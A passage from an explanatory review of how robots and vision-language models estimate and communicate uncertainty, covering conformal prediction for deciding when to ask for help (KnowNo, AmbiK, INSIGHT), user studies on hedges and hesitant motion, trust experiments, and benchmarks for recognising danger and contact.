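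The rule works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 scores are sorted. In 18 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the right answer. This assumes exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases, old and new, carries no information.

Set coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer, stays at the target even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated. If the model is overconfident, it will have given some right answers in the calibration data a very low probability. This raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. A poor confidence signal therefore leads the robot to ask more questions.

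### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over all the calibration data the developer might have collected, as well as over new cases. With only 19 calibration cases, there is about an 8% chance that the resulting threshold has a long-run coverage below 80%. More cases reduce this risk. With fewer than nine cases, k is larger than n and the robot has to keep every option.

The average can also hide differences between people and situations. If four in five requests are clear and the sets always contain the right answer for them, coverage on the remaining fifth can be as low as 50% while the total is still 90%. If someone phrases requests unusually, all of their requests may fall in that fifth, so the guarantee doesn't mean 90% coverage for a particular person or situation.

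Even when 90% of the sets contain the right answer, fewer than nine in ten of the robot's unaided actions may be right. Suppose the robot asks for help in 60 of 100 cases, and all 60 of those sets contain the right answer. The ten misses then fall among the 40 cases where the robot acts alone, so a quarter of its unaided actions are wrong. This share matters more to someone standing next to the robot than set coverage does, and conformal prediction doesn't control it. The basic method also treats harmless and dangerous misses alike.

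A set can contain only options on the list. On EPIC-KITCHENS-100, the ten guesses that Du and colleagues obtained included the right action only about 12% of the time, so no threshold could have produced sets with 90% coverage. A "none of these" option helps only if the model selects it when the other options are all wrong.

The person may also give a wrong answer. If a robot with 90% coverage always asked someone who answers correctly 80% of the time, like the simulated person in Pathak and Krishna's test, it would end up with the right option in only 72% of cases.

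A changed workplace breaks the exchangeability assumption. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, measured the effect on navigation models, which follow written instructions through photographed buildings by choosing one viewpoint after another. A route consists of several decisions, so 90% coverage per decision isn't enough to cover 90% of routes from start to finish. With six independent decisions per route, only 53% of routes would be fully covered. They therefore scored each route by its worst step and calibrated on whole routes.

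When the calibration and test routes came from the same pool, average route coverage was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. When the researchers calibrated in buildings used to train the models and tested in new ones, coverage fell below the target for five of the six combinations of model and dataset. A robot that moves to a different kitchen would need new calibration cases from that kitchen.

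Calibrating on whole routes also makes the sets larger, because one difficult step determines a route's score. With a 90% target, the DUET model's sets contained 6.7 options on average, compared with 2.6 when the researchers calibrated on single steps. However, the smaller sets covered only about 85% of steps, which is below the 90% target even for single steps.

### KnowNo and its test on ambiguous kitchen tasks

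Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) popularised this use of conformal prediction in *Robots That Ask For Help*. In their method, KnowNo, a language model proposes several next actions as lettered options. Software uses the probability the model assigns to each letter to build the prediction set. If the set contains one action, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it asks for help.

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) reports that on a set of 300 short requests to a mobile robot arm, KnowNo had a success rate of 87% and the robot asked for help in 86% of cases. When Ivanova and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate was 79% and the help rate was similar.

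The high success rate therefore depended on the robot asking many questions. Ivanova and colleagues count 170 ambiguous requests among the 300. If the original test had the same mix, the robot must have asked about at least two-thirds of the clear requests too. It acted without help on 14 of every 100 requests, but the two averages don't show how many of those actions were right.

The requests in this set are simple, with one step and three or four objects. AmbiK is a harder dataset of 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, each pair with a clear and an ambiguous version. For example, in a kitchen with a ceramic mug and a glass mug, the clear version asks for coffee in a ceramic mug and the ambiguous version asks for coffee in a mug. Each kitchen is a list of about 23 objects on average, so the dataset tests language models on text, without pictures or a robot.

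Ivanova and colleagues sorted the ambiguous tasks by what the robot needs to know. In 42% of them, the answer depends on the person's preferences, so the robot should ask. In 42.5%, common sense is enough, for example to work out that bread should be toasted in a toaster. The remaining 15.5% concern safety, such as which plate can go in the microwave, and the researchers expect the robot to work these out itself too.

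They tested KnowNo and two related methods. LAP adjusts each option's probability according to whether the action is feasible. LofreeCP uses repeated answers instead of token probabilities. Each method had 100 calibration examples and a coverage target of 80%. The table shows some of the help rates.

| Method and model | Clear tasks | Preferences | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
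| KnowNo, Llama 3 8B | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LAP, Llama 3 8B | 8% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| LofreeCP, Llama 2 7B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

How often the robot asked for help depended on the method and the model, and hardly at all on whether the task was ambiguous. A useful method would make the robot ask often about preferences and seldom about anything else, but none of these methods did. With LofreeCP and GPT-4, the robot even asked least often about preferences.

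Some of this failure may come from how the researchers applied conformal prediction. They publish a threshold for each model, and KnowNo's help rates make sense only if this threshold is the minimum probability an option needs to stay in the set. For the GPT models the threshold is 1.00, which no second option can reach, so the robot could never ask for help. Correct calibration would produce such a strict minimum only if the model nearly always gave the right answer a probability close to 1. GPT-4 probably did not, since its KnowNo sets in the tests contained less than 10% of the keywords that describe the intended action.

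Another result contradicts the help rates. Ivanova and colleagues report that KnowNo with GPT-3.5 produced a larger set for the ambiguous version in 27% of pairs, but a help rate of zero means that no set had more than one option. AmbiK is therefore weak evidence against conformal prediction itself. The Llama results are better evidence that a model can ask many questions without responding to ambiguity, though these are small models from 2023 and 2024.

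The scoring also counts a question about a microwave-safe plate as a mistake, even though a household might rather be asked than risk melting a plate, and the researchers consider unnecessary questions more acceptable when they concern safety.

### Separating what the person wants from what the robot can do

KnowNo assumes the robot can carry out whichever option the person chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. In this paper, a robot arm's learned controller proposes ten movement sequences at a time. A second model predicts the camera images each sequence would produce, and a VLM, Gemini 3 Flash, describes each predicted result in a sentence. Another VLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then gives each distinct result a probability of being what the person asked for. It can also choose "none of the above".

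The prediction set determines what the robot does next. If it contains a single movement, the robot executes it. If it contains several options, the robot asks a question, rewrites the instruction to include the answer, and checks again. If only "none of the above" is left, the robot asks the person to steer it by hand, and the researchers use the recording to train a correction to the controller.

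Raw VLM probabilities make this robot ask too often. Each set is meant to contain all the right options, so for "move the cup to a bin" it should include both bins. Suppose an overconfident VLM gives the left bin 0.95 and the right bin 0.03. The score for this case is then 0.97. If enough calibration cases look like this, the threshold rises to 0.97 and the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.03. Even for a clear request, the set will then often include a second, implausible option, and the robot will ask about it.

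Yuan and colleagues therefore divide the judgement into steps. The VLM first lists what the person might want and how likely each intent is. It then judges how well each predicted result fits each intent. Software combines the two:

P(result | request) = sum over all intents of P(result | intent) × P(intent | request)

One of their examples is the request "Put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", when all ten proposed movements lead to the right-hand hole. Asked directly, a VLM strongly favours the right-hand hole, because the only alternative on the list is "none of the above". Suppose that it instead first gives a probability of 0.6 to a right-handed person and 0.4 to a left-handed one. For the right-handed person, "right-hand hole" fits with 0.95 and "none" with 0.05, and for the left-handed person it is the other way round. The combined probabilities are

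right-hand hole: 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59

none of the above: 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.41

When an option needs a probability of at least 0.35 to stay in the set, both options stay and the robot asks which hand the person uses. If the person answers "left", the probability of "none" rises to 0.95 and only "none" stays in the set. The request is now clear, but the robot can't carry it out, so it asks for a demonstration instead of another question.

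This also shortens the sets for clear requests. In nearly all the ambiguous calibration cases, both correct options had a probability of at least 0.3, so the threshold could stay strict enough to exclude implausible options in other cases.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated task and on two tasks with a real arm, placing a cup in one of two bins and inserting a block into one of two holes. They calibrated it on 80 instructions for each task, half of them ambiguous, with a coverage target of 85%. The method reached the target while asking fewer questions than it did with raw scores. Letting the VLM reason in writing before it gave its probabilities raised help rates to nearly 100%, because the VLM found ambiguity almost everywhere.

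The VLM's stated probabilities worked better than its token probabilities, which often favoured one option too strongly. Ferdous found the reverse on food photographs. This may be because Ferdous asked his models to rate their confidence in an answer they had already chosen, whereas this VLM divided its probability among several options.

The table shows how 20 clear and 20 ambiguous requests in the cup task ended. The first system in each group uses a VLM to choose a movement but has no calibration. The last system has also learned from people's corrections.

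| Requests and system | Right action | Justified request for help | Wrong action | Needless request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, uncalibrated | 16 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Clear, calibrated | 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear, after learning | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ambiguous, uncalibrated | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Ambiguous, calibrated | 13 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Ambiguous, after learning | 16 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Calibration and asking questions made little difference on clear requests, but they cut wrong actions on ambiguous ones from eight to two. Learning raised the success rate in both groups, which Yuan and colleagues emphasise, but it also doubled the number of wrong actions in both, because the robot no longer ended any trial by asking for help. The increases in wrong actions were only one trial in one group and two in the other, so they could be due to chance. If they are real, a robot that learns from its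 helpers may stop asking before it is good enough to act without help.

In the cup task, the final system succeeded in 85% of all trials, which the researchers take as support for their guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the VLM's choice among the described results, and it assumes that the predicted images and their descriptions are correct. The test instructions also came from the same list as the calibration instructions, so these results don't show how the robot would handle new wording. In the block task, which requires more precision, the success rate was 75% for clear requests and 70% for ambiguous ones.

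### Help requests from a VLA's token probabilities

A robot can also need help after it has understood the request and started to move. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, try to detect this from the token probabilities of π0-FAST, a VLA that outputs its movements as tokens. They compute four measures of uncertainty for each token, including entropy. A small additional network uses the whole sequence to decide before each action chunk whether the robot should proceed or ask for help.

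The researchers trained this network in two ways. In one version, an expert labelled each step of the recorded runs by whether the planned movement contributed to the task. In the other, the network learned only from whether each run succeeded or failed, which takes much less work to record. As an alternative, they tested conformal prediction with a single uncertainty score per step and a 20% limit on the share of necessary requests it could miss.

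In 160 runs of a real arm in a toy kitchen, the conformal method calibrated on step labels missed 18% of the steps that needed help, which met its guarantee. But only about a third of its requests were justified, and its accuracy was 48%, no better than tossing a coin. The network trained on step labels missed slightly more, 22%, but 80% of its requests were justified. The conformal guarantee limits only missed requests, so a robot can meet it and still ask for needless help so often that people would not want to work with it.

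Karli and colleagues attribute the difference to the sequence of uncertainty values, which a single score per step discards. They also counted requests for help during whole runs.

| Method | Requests per successful run | Requests per failed run | Step of first request in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on step labels | 0.71 | 7.06 | 5.6 |
| Network trained on outcomes | 0.12 | 1.57 | 7.9 |
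| Conformal prediction calibrated on outcomes | 0.46 | 1.72 | 6.9 |

The network trained on step labels asked for help early and often in runs that were going to fail, but it also interrupted successful runs. The network trained on outcomes rarely interrupted successful runs, but it asked later when something went wrong and detected fewer than one in five of the steps that needed help. These figures count requests for help and don't show how many tasks that help rescued.

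All the methods became less reliable when the researchers moved the objects or introduced new ones. The conformal method then raised many false alarms, which is consistent with these changes breaking its exchangeability assumption. The networks trained on step labels from the real arm still had surprisingly high accuracy after a larger change, to a simulation with different tasks and a differently trained version of the VLA.

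The expert's labels cover only progress on the task, not the safety of people nearby. The network also doesn't explain why the robot is asking for help, so the person has to find out whether it has misjudged a grasp, lost sight of the object or misunderstood the instruction.

### How often a robot should ask

Researchers disagree more about how many questions a person should have to answer than about whether robots should ask at all. In their navigation tests, Feliren and colleagues let DUET ask for the right next step whenever its prediction set exceeded a certain size, and this was very effective.

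| DUET asks when the set has | Ask rate | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| (never) | 0% | 71.2% |
| more than 15 options | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| more than 8 options | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| more than 1 option | 68.7% | 98.8% |

The robot gains less from each additional question. Raising the ask rate from zero to 32.3% increased success by about 20 percentage points, while raising it by a further 36 points added only 8 points. A developer could reasonably stop at the middle setting, but the robot then acts on its first choice even when eight options are still open, so the coverage guarantee no longer applies to its actions.

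The simulation also makes asking for help look better than it would be in a building with people, because the helper was software that knew the whole map and always answered correctly, no matter how many questions it got. Feliren and colleagues chose the size limits after seeing the test results, and they recommend using separate data to choose them and testing them with human operators.

Frequent questions return work to the person. At KnowNo's help rate of 86%, someone who gives the robot seven requests has to answer about six questions. Longer sets also make the questions less useful. A person can quickly answer "The left bin or the right one?", but listing seven options is hardly more helpful than asking the person to repeat the request. Even a short question may disrupt someone whose hands are busy, and the robot has to hold a safe position until the person answers.

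Yuan and colleagues, however, argue that a question is less of a burden than having a person steer the arm. They measured the share of each run during which a person had to intervene. In the cup task, it was 6% with their method, 10% when a person watched the robot and took over at will, and 16% when the robot asked for a takeover whenever several versions of its controller disagreed. In the block task, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%, in the same order.

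In these figures, a question counts as a single time step, however long the person needs to understand and answer it. If questions counted for more, the one-percentage-point lead over the watching person in the block task could disappear. But the measure also leaves out the effort of watching, which a robot that asks reliably would spare the person.

Models seldom ask for help on their own, so they need a rule that makes them ask. Whether the rule makes them ask too often depends on how disruptive an interruption is compared with how harmful a wrong action is. Even when both are known, the overall help rate isn't enough to judge the rule, because it doesn't show which tasks the robot asked about. KnowNo with Llama 3 8B asked about half of the preference tasks in AmbiK and half of the clear ones. In a household where half the requests depend on preferences, a robot that asked about every preference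 task and no clear one could have the same overall help rate, but a robot using KnowNo would still guess at half of the choices that belong to the person.

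## Telling a human partner that the model is unsure

A robot can tell a person that it is unsure by asking a question, such as "The left bin or the right one?" It can also act on its best guess and add a hedge, such as "I'm not sure this is the one you meant", or show doubt by hesitating. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) separates four abilities that such a message depends on: the model has to detect its uncertainty and express it, and the person has to notice it and be able to act on it.

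A robot asked to fetch "the bottle" from a shelf with two bottles can fail in several ways. The model may put all its confidence on one bottle, or it may split its confidence between the two and the robot may take one without telling the person. If the robot does give a warning, the person may not hear it over a running tap, or may hear it but be unable to see what the gripper is holding.

### Placing puzzle pieces from a description

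Poelitz and colleagues studied this problem with recorded conversations from a puzzle task on a screen, without a robot. A person, the Helper, saw a target pattern of four pieces. A VLM, the Worker, saw 24 available pieces, many of them alike, but not the target. The Helper described a piece, and the Worker placed one and replied with a message. The Helper couldn't see the Worker's board, so this message was the only evidence of what the Worker had done. Often the Worker just repeated the Helper's vague description.

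The researchers compared three confidence signals on 554 placements by GPT-4.1, 53% of which were right. The first was the probability of the token for the chosen piece's number. The second was the same probability after temperature scaling, fitted on separate data. For the third, they asked the model in a separate query to distribute probability among all 24 pieces.

| Signal | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
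|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.644 |
| Token probability, rescaled | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.623 |
| Requested distribution | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.648 |

The requested distribution was far better calibrated than the raw token probability. Its AUROC for separating right from wrong placements was only 0.003 higher, well within the margin of error, although Poelitz and colleagues say it separates them better. Rescaling the token probability removed nearly as much calibration error without a second query. The main advantage of the requested distribution is that it also works for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, whose token probabilities the researchers couldn't obtain. All three signals separate right from wrong placements only moderately well.

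### Vague instructions and look-alike pieces

To find out what the requested distribution responds to, the researchers rewrote the Helper's instructions at four levels of detail. The most detailed gave the piece's number, colour, pattern and position. The vaguest were "Place the pink piece" and "Place the next piece". From the most detailed level to the vaguest, the error rate rose from 0 to 77%, and the distribution's entropy rose from 1.29 (equivalent to an even split over about 4 pieces) to 2.77 (an even split over 16). Entropy should rise with the error rate, but it indicated considerable doubt even when the instruction gave the piece's number and the model made no mistakes.

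In a second test, the instruction stayed the same and the board changed. On one board, the target was the only piece of its kind, for example the only spiral. On another, the researchers added five similar pieces. Errors rose from 19% to 50%, but entropy hardly changed. Splitting the probability evenly among six spirals instead of putting it all on one would raise the entropy by 1.79. With images, the actual increase was about 0.1 for each of the three models.

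The reason is that the models moved their confidence to a different piece instead of spreading it across several. When the researchers added the look-alikes, the model's top choice changed in 38% of cases with images, and 79% of these changes were to a piece in the look-alike group. Confidence in the top choice fell only slightly, and by about the same amount whether or not the choice changed. The model therefore chose the wrong spiral almost as confidently as it had chosen the right one.

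"The pink piece" on an ordinary board and "the spiral piece" on a crowded one are ambiguous for the same reason, because several pieces fit the description. The models responded to the missing words but largely not to the extra pieces. As on VLM-UQBench, the extra candidates raised uncertainty by a statistically reliable amount, but here the increase was too small to affect what the models did. A household robot could have the same trouble with "the blue mug" after someone buys another. Poelitz and colleagues suggest that a better trigger for a warning would also account for how easily the objects in view can be confused.

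Some errors came from misreading the images. When the researchers described the board and pieces in text instead, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 53% to 66% and GPT-5's from 58% to 72%, while GPT-5.5 improved only slightly. GPT-5's uncertainty was slightly higher with text, although it made fewer mistakes.

### How often the models ask

The models rarely expressed uncertainty to the Helper. The table shows how often they responded with a clarifying question when the Helper told them to place a piece, and how many of the pieces they placed were wrong.

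| Model | Wrong placements, images | Questions, images | Questions, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 42% | 16.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33% | 6.2% | 8.8% |

Nearly all the models' questions named the piece that caused the confusion, and vague hedges appeared in less than 1% of turns. So the models could ask useful questions but rarely did. GPT-5.5, the newest of the three, asked much less often than GPT-5, even though it got a third of its placements wrong.

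With images, GPT-5 asked questions on 22% of the turns where the original Worker had placed the wrong piece and on 11% of those where it had placed the right one. This suggests that GPT-5 asked more often on difficult turns, but it doesn't show whether the questions would have prevented GPT-5's own mistakes. With text, GPT-5 asked about equally often on both kinds of turn.

The newer models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, held back more as instructions became vaguer. The share of turns on which they placed a piece fell by more than 20 percentage points with each step towards vagueness, compared with 9 points for GPT-4.1. Look-alike pieces had no such effect when the models were given images.

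Moghaddam and Alipour's review also found that deployed language models rarely hedge unless someone prompts them to, and that when prompted, they mostly express too much confidence. Experiments with people link such overconfident messages to excessive reliance on the model.

### What people accept

To test the human side, Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded conversations up to one of the Worker's messages. The participants took the Helper's perspective and rated how likely the placement was to be right and how confident the Worker sounded. They then chose whether to accept the placement, have it changed, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Each person saw one of five versions:

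- **Generic:** the Worker's original message.
- **Described:** the original message plus a precise description of the piece it had placed.
- **Hedged:** the same description, with an expression of doubt added to about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones.
- **Self-hedged:** the same description and wording of doubt, added whenever the entropy of GPT-4.1's requested distribution was above a threshold.
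- **Visible board:** the original message with a view of the Worker's board.

Only 36% of the rated placements were right, because the researchers used the first two puzzles of each session, before the partners had developed shared names for the pieces. The last column uses this accuracy to combine the two acceptance rates into the share of correct decisions, which are right placements accepted and wrong ones not accepted.

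| Version | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted | Apparent confidence (0–100) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 79% | 78% | 86 | 43% |
| Described | 79% | 57% | 86 | 56% |
| Hedged | 74% | 36% | 59 | 67% |
| Self-hedged | 60% | 50% | 57 | 54% |
| Visible board | 65% | 30% | 83 | 68% |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong placements equally often. With a precise description, they accepted wrong placements 21 percentage points less often, although the Worker sounded no less sure. The description helped because people could compare "the blue spiral" with what they had asked for. Moghaddam and Alipour similarly report that explanations reduce over-reliance only when they make an answer easy to check.

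Well-placed hedges reduced acceptance of wrong placements by another 21 points, though the evidence for this further reduction is weaker (p = 0.049). Together, the description and the hedges worked about as well as letting people see the board.

Participants would have been correct 64% of the time if they had accepted nothing from their partner, which is better than they did with three of the five versions and nearly as good as they did with the other two. They would never have finished a puzzle that way, but the comparison shows how much they trusted a partner that was usually wrong.

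The participants only stated what they would do, and their choices had no effect on the conversation. In a live task, a person might notice after a few failures that the Worker is unreliable. Poelitz and colleagues cite earlier research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy people observed affected acceptance more than the model's stated confidence did.

### Why the successful hedge needed the answers

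In the Hedged version, the researchers already knew which placements were wrong. They call this knowledge an oracle, and no working system has one. Every hedged placement was wrong, so participants could have avoided all mistakes on those turns by rejecting them. They still accepted 34% of these placements, compared with 59% when the same placements had no hedge.

The Self-hedged version used only information that a real system would have. It hedged 42 placements, of which 29 (69%) were wrong. Since 64% of all rated placements were wrong, hedging at random would have done almost as well. The confidence the model gave when asked had an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level, over the turns in the study, compared with 0.65 over all 554 placements. People could therefore learn almost nothing from the hedges about whether a placement was right.

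People did notice these hedges. The Worker sounded just as unsure as in the Hedged version, so the third ability was intact, but the hedges misdirected the fourth. Acceptance of correct placements dropped from 87% to 49% when they came with a hedge. Acceptance of wrong placements without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the missing hedge as reassurance.

Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. People were worse at telling right placements from wrong ones with these hedges than with the description alone, which supports the conclusion, but the difference could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that these hedges worked less well than the oracle's. People's acceptance rates for right and wrong placements differed by 37 percentage points with the oracle's hedges and by only 10 with those based on the model's own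 signal.

The study also doesn't show how hedges based on a better signal would work. For GPT-5.5, the researchers calculated that hedging whenever entropy was at or above the median would flag 68% of wrong placements and 41% of right ones. With an error rate of 33%, 45% of the hedged placements would then be wrong, compared with 21% of the others. These hedges would be useful, but most hedged placements would still be right, so the person should check them rather than reject them. They can do this only if checking is easy.

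Hedges also make more work for people. Poelitz and colleagues didn't measure workload directly, but the responses participants chose give a rough idea of it. Participants asked for an explanation or gave a more specific instruction in 17% of cases with the original messages and 29% with hedges, whether or not the hedges were well placed. They also rated the conversation smoothest with the original messages, at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the Hedged version and 3.0 for the visible board. A developer who relied on user satisfaction would therefore have picked the original messages, even though people caught the fewest mistakes with them.

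### When the person can't use the warning

Other screen-based experiments show that a warning can change people's behaviour without improving their decisions. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Poelitz and colleagues, answers that began with phrases like "I'm not sure" lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers, but their accuracy didn't improve. Zhang and colleagues found that people relied more on a model when it displayed high rather than low confidence, but their decisions were no better because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them.

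When the model warns its human partner that a request at the fridge is ambiguous, the partner is the one person who can clarify it. But the partner may be no better informed than the model if the warning is that it can't tell whether a container is microwave-safe.

*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) gave participants help in judging whether an AI's confidence was too high or too low. Most of them noticed when it was, but they then also trusted the AI's predictions less and used them too little, which made the joint result worse.

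Telling people what a system is good at may be more useful. In Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn's *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, people who received guidance on capabilities alongside the uncertainty display were better at relying on themselves when they should. The gain in overall team performance was less clear. People working with a robot might be told, for example, that it recognises kitchen objects well but often confuses similar ones.

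A system can also show the person what it is about to do. In *CLARA*, Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama 3.2 11B to ask questions about requests such as "tidy the desk up". The model asked where things should go, and other software then generated a picture of the finished desk for the person to approve. Like the precise descriptions in the puzzle study, the picture lets the person check the result, but before anything has moved.

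Six people rated how well the final picture matched their intention. CLARA averaged 2.9 out of 5, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produced a picture without any questions to the user, averaged 1.4. Gemini had no access to the participants' preferences, so the difference mainly shows that the missing information matters. Even with the questions, CLARA's average was below the middle of the scale. Like the puzzle study, the test involved no robot.

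### Robots that show doubt by hesitating

A person working beside a robot can often see which object the arm is moving towards, much as the board was visible in the puzzle study. Movement can therefore show what the robot has chosen and how sure it is, without a screen or speech. According to *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (Bector, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026), the ISO 10218-2:2025 requirements for robots that work with people limit speed, distance and contact force, but they don't specify how a robot should communicate its confidence.

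Hough and Schlangen (2017), in *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It*, built a pick-and-place robot that follows spoken requests and updates its estimate of the intended object after every word. When it is less sure, it waits longer or moves more slowly. In one example, speech recognition turns "green" into "grey" and the robot starts moving towards a blue object. The person says "no", and the robot rules out that object and changes course. The slow movement gives the person time to notice the mistake and correct it.

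Observers could reliably judge how uncertain this robot was when it used the more expressive of two strategies. But expressing doubt can make a robot look less capable. An earlier experiment, *Investigating Fluidity for Human-Robot Interaction with Real-time, Real-world Grounding Strategies* (Hough and Schlangen, 2016), compared a robot acting fluidly with it first making sure it had understood the request. In simple situations, people thought the more fluid robot understood them better.

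Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested how people respond to such a signal when they stand next to the robot. In a laboratory set up as a packing station, 36 participants packed pill boxes with a robot arm and were asked to imagine that some of the pills might be defective. For each box, the robot indicated its confidence that the pills were fine, and the participant decided whether to ship the package or test it further.

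Half the participants saw the confidence on a small screen attached to the arm, as a grid of highlighted pill boxes. For the others, the robot hovered over the box and then carried it more slowly when its confidence c was low:

hovering time = 6 × (1 − c) seconds

carrying time = 5 + 5 × (1 − c) seconds

A box with a confidence of 0.2 therefore took 13.8 seconds, compared with 5 seconds for a box the robot was certain about. On a production line, a delay of almost nine seconds for each low-confidence box would itself be disruptive.

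Each participant packed three batches of ten boxes. In one, the robot was always 100% confident. In the others, its confidence was mostly between 90 and 99% or mostly between 15 and 25%. Participants responded to the signal, shipping an average of 8.4, 7.2 and 1.9 packages per batch, respectively. The difference between the first two batches wasn't statistically significant, although the researchers considered shipping correct only at 100% confidence. By that standard, participants often shipped medicine when the robot was almost certain but not certain enough.

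Hesitation and the screen also led to different decisions. In the batch where the robot was always certain, 12 of the 18 people who watched its movements correctly shipped all ten packages, compared with 7 of the 18 who used the screen. Six people in the screen group changed their minds at least once in this batch, and nobody in the movement group did. But across all three batches, the movement group shipped an average of 7.0 packages per batch and the screen group 4.7. Reading confidence from movement seems to have made people more willing to ship in general, which helps only when the pills are fine.

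An online video test that Schömbs and colleagues ran before the experiment helps explain this. Viewers recognised low confidence from the robot's hesitant movements in 90 to 100% of cases, but they identified high (92%) or complete (100%) confidence only about half the time, so hesitation was poor at conveying the difference between those two levels. With the grid of pill boxes, viewers were right in 70 to 90% of cases at every confidence level.

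The robot's confidence values came from the researchers, not from a model. The experiment therefore tests whether people notice and use a signal, as the puzzle study did with the oracle's hedges. It doesn't show what would happen if the robot hesitated over the wrong boxes.

Bector and colleagues try to convey more than one degree of doubt. They combined approaching, pausing, retreating, probing and twitching movements of a robot arm to express confidence, curiosity, hesitance, fear or inactivity. To express curiosity, for example, the robot moves towards the object while looking at it from different sides. When people watched videos of the movements, their most common answer for each one was the intended state. Knowing whether a robot is gathering information or stuck could help a person decide whether to wait or step in. But the viewers only had to name the state, and nobody was working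 within the arm's reach.

### Trust and caught mistakes

Many experiments with physical robots measure trust, but trust ratings don't reliably show whether people can tell when the robot is wrong. In *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026), people who worked with a more responsive robot gave it an average trust score of 67, compared with 39 for the control version. Task accuracy was 66% with the more responsive robot and 60% with the control, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison covers the 24 sessions left after the researchers excluded five in which communication had largely failed.

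*The Effect of Robot Skill Level and Communication* (2023) reports that a physical robot's communication had no measurable effect on people's trust, though they trusted the robot less when it performed badly. In *Trust and Cognitive Load During Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), even the robot's error rate had no significant overall effect on how trust changed during the interaction.

None of these robots warned people about uncertain decisions, and neither did the robots in two experiments on how robots behave around their mistakes. The findings of those experiments differ. In *Believing in BERT* (2016), 15 of 21 people preferred an expressive robot that made more mistakes to an efficient one that didn't communicate. They responded particularly well when it seemed to be aware of its error and expressed regret. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser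 and colleagues, 2026), 50 people talked and made joint decisions with the humanoid robot Pepper, and its mistakes made them more suspicious, especially when it was expressive. Apologizing after a mistake may repair the relationship, but a robot has to give a warning while the person can still stop it.

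## Recognising danger before and during contact

To warn people of danger, a robot has to recognise scenes that look dangerous, such as a knife at the edge of a table or a person walking close to a machine. It also has to judge whether its own body is touching a person or will touch them within the next second, which depends on its size, the position of its camera, and the directions in which it and the person are moving. A VLM can be good at recognising dangerous scenes but poor at judging contact.

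### Dangerous scenes and dangerous moments

Several benchmarks test whether models can name a danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduces ASIMOV-2.0, which is based on hospital injury reports and a list of safety constraints for robots. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two image and video generators turned these into written scenarios, pictures and clips. A model that does well on the benchmark can identify what tends to injure people, but it may still be unable to estimate how far the robot's arm is from someone.

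*Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?* (2026) comes closer to the robot's situation because it uses 1,243 pictures from a robot's own camera. The pictures are sorted into four levels of danger according to how close and how crowded the people are. But a single picture doesn't show which way the people are moving.

VLMs can also misjudge when a hazard is present. *EgoSafetyBench* (Panpatil, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested ten VLMs as safety guards on 1,200 scenes from a robot's viewpoint, including harmless and hazardous ones, labelled every half second. The models often recognised that a video contained a hazard but missed the moments when it was present, especially if the hazard depended on context. A robot that has to stop at the right moment gains little from knowing only that the video as a whole is dangerous. Most of the videos were synthetic,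 but the models ranked in nearly the same order on 20 real clips.

### A test of contact in simulated homes

Wang, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, test how well models judge collisions involving the robot's own body. Their benchmark, TouchSafeBench, simulates Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, sharing furnished rooms with a person. The robot either follows the person or moves objects near the person. The 2,940 episodes combine 49 scenes, these two activities, ten random starting points and three human figures. The simulator records every contact, so nobody has to judge from a picture whether the robot touched something.

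The researchers then drew 450 clips for each of two questions. The first is whether the robot is operating safely, touching its surroundings, or touching the person. The second is whether either kind of collision is about to happen. For each question, each of the three answers is correct for 150 clips. Each clip shows three moments, normally from a camera on the robot's arm and another on the person's head. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 answered both questions.

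The main measure is macro-F1. For each possible answer, the F1 score combines the cases a model misses with its false alarms:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

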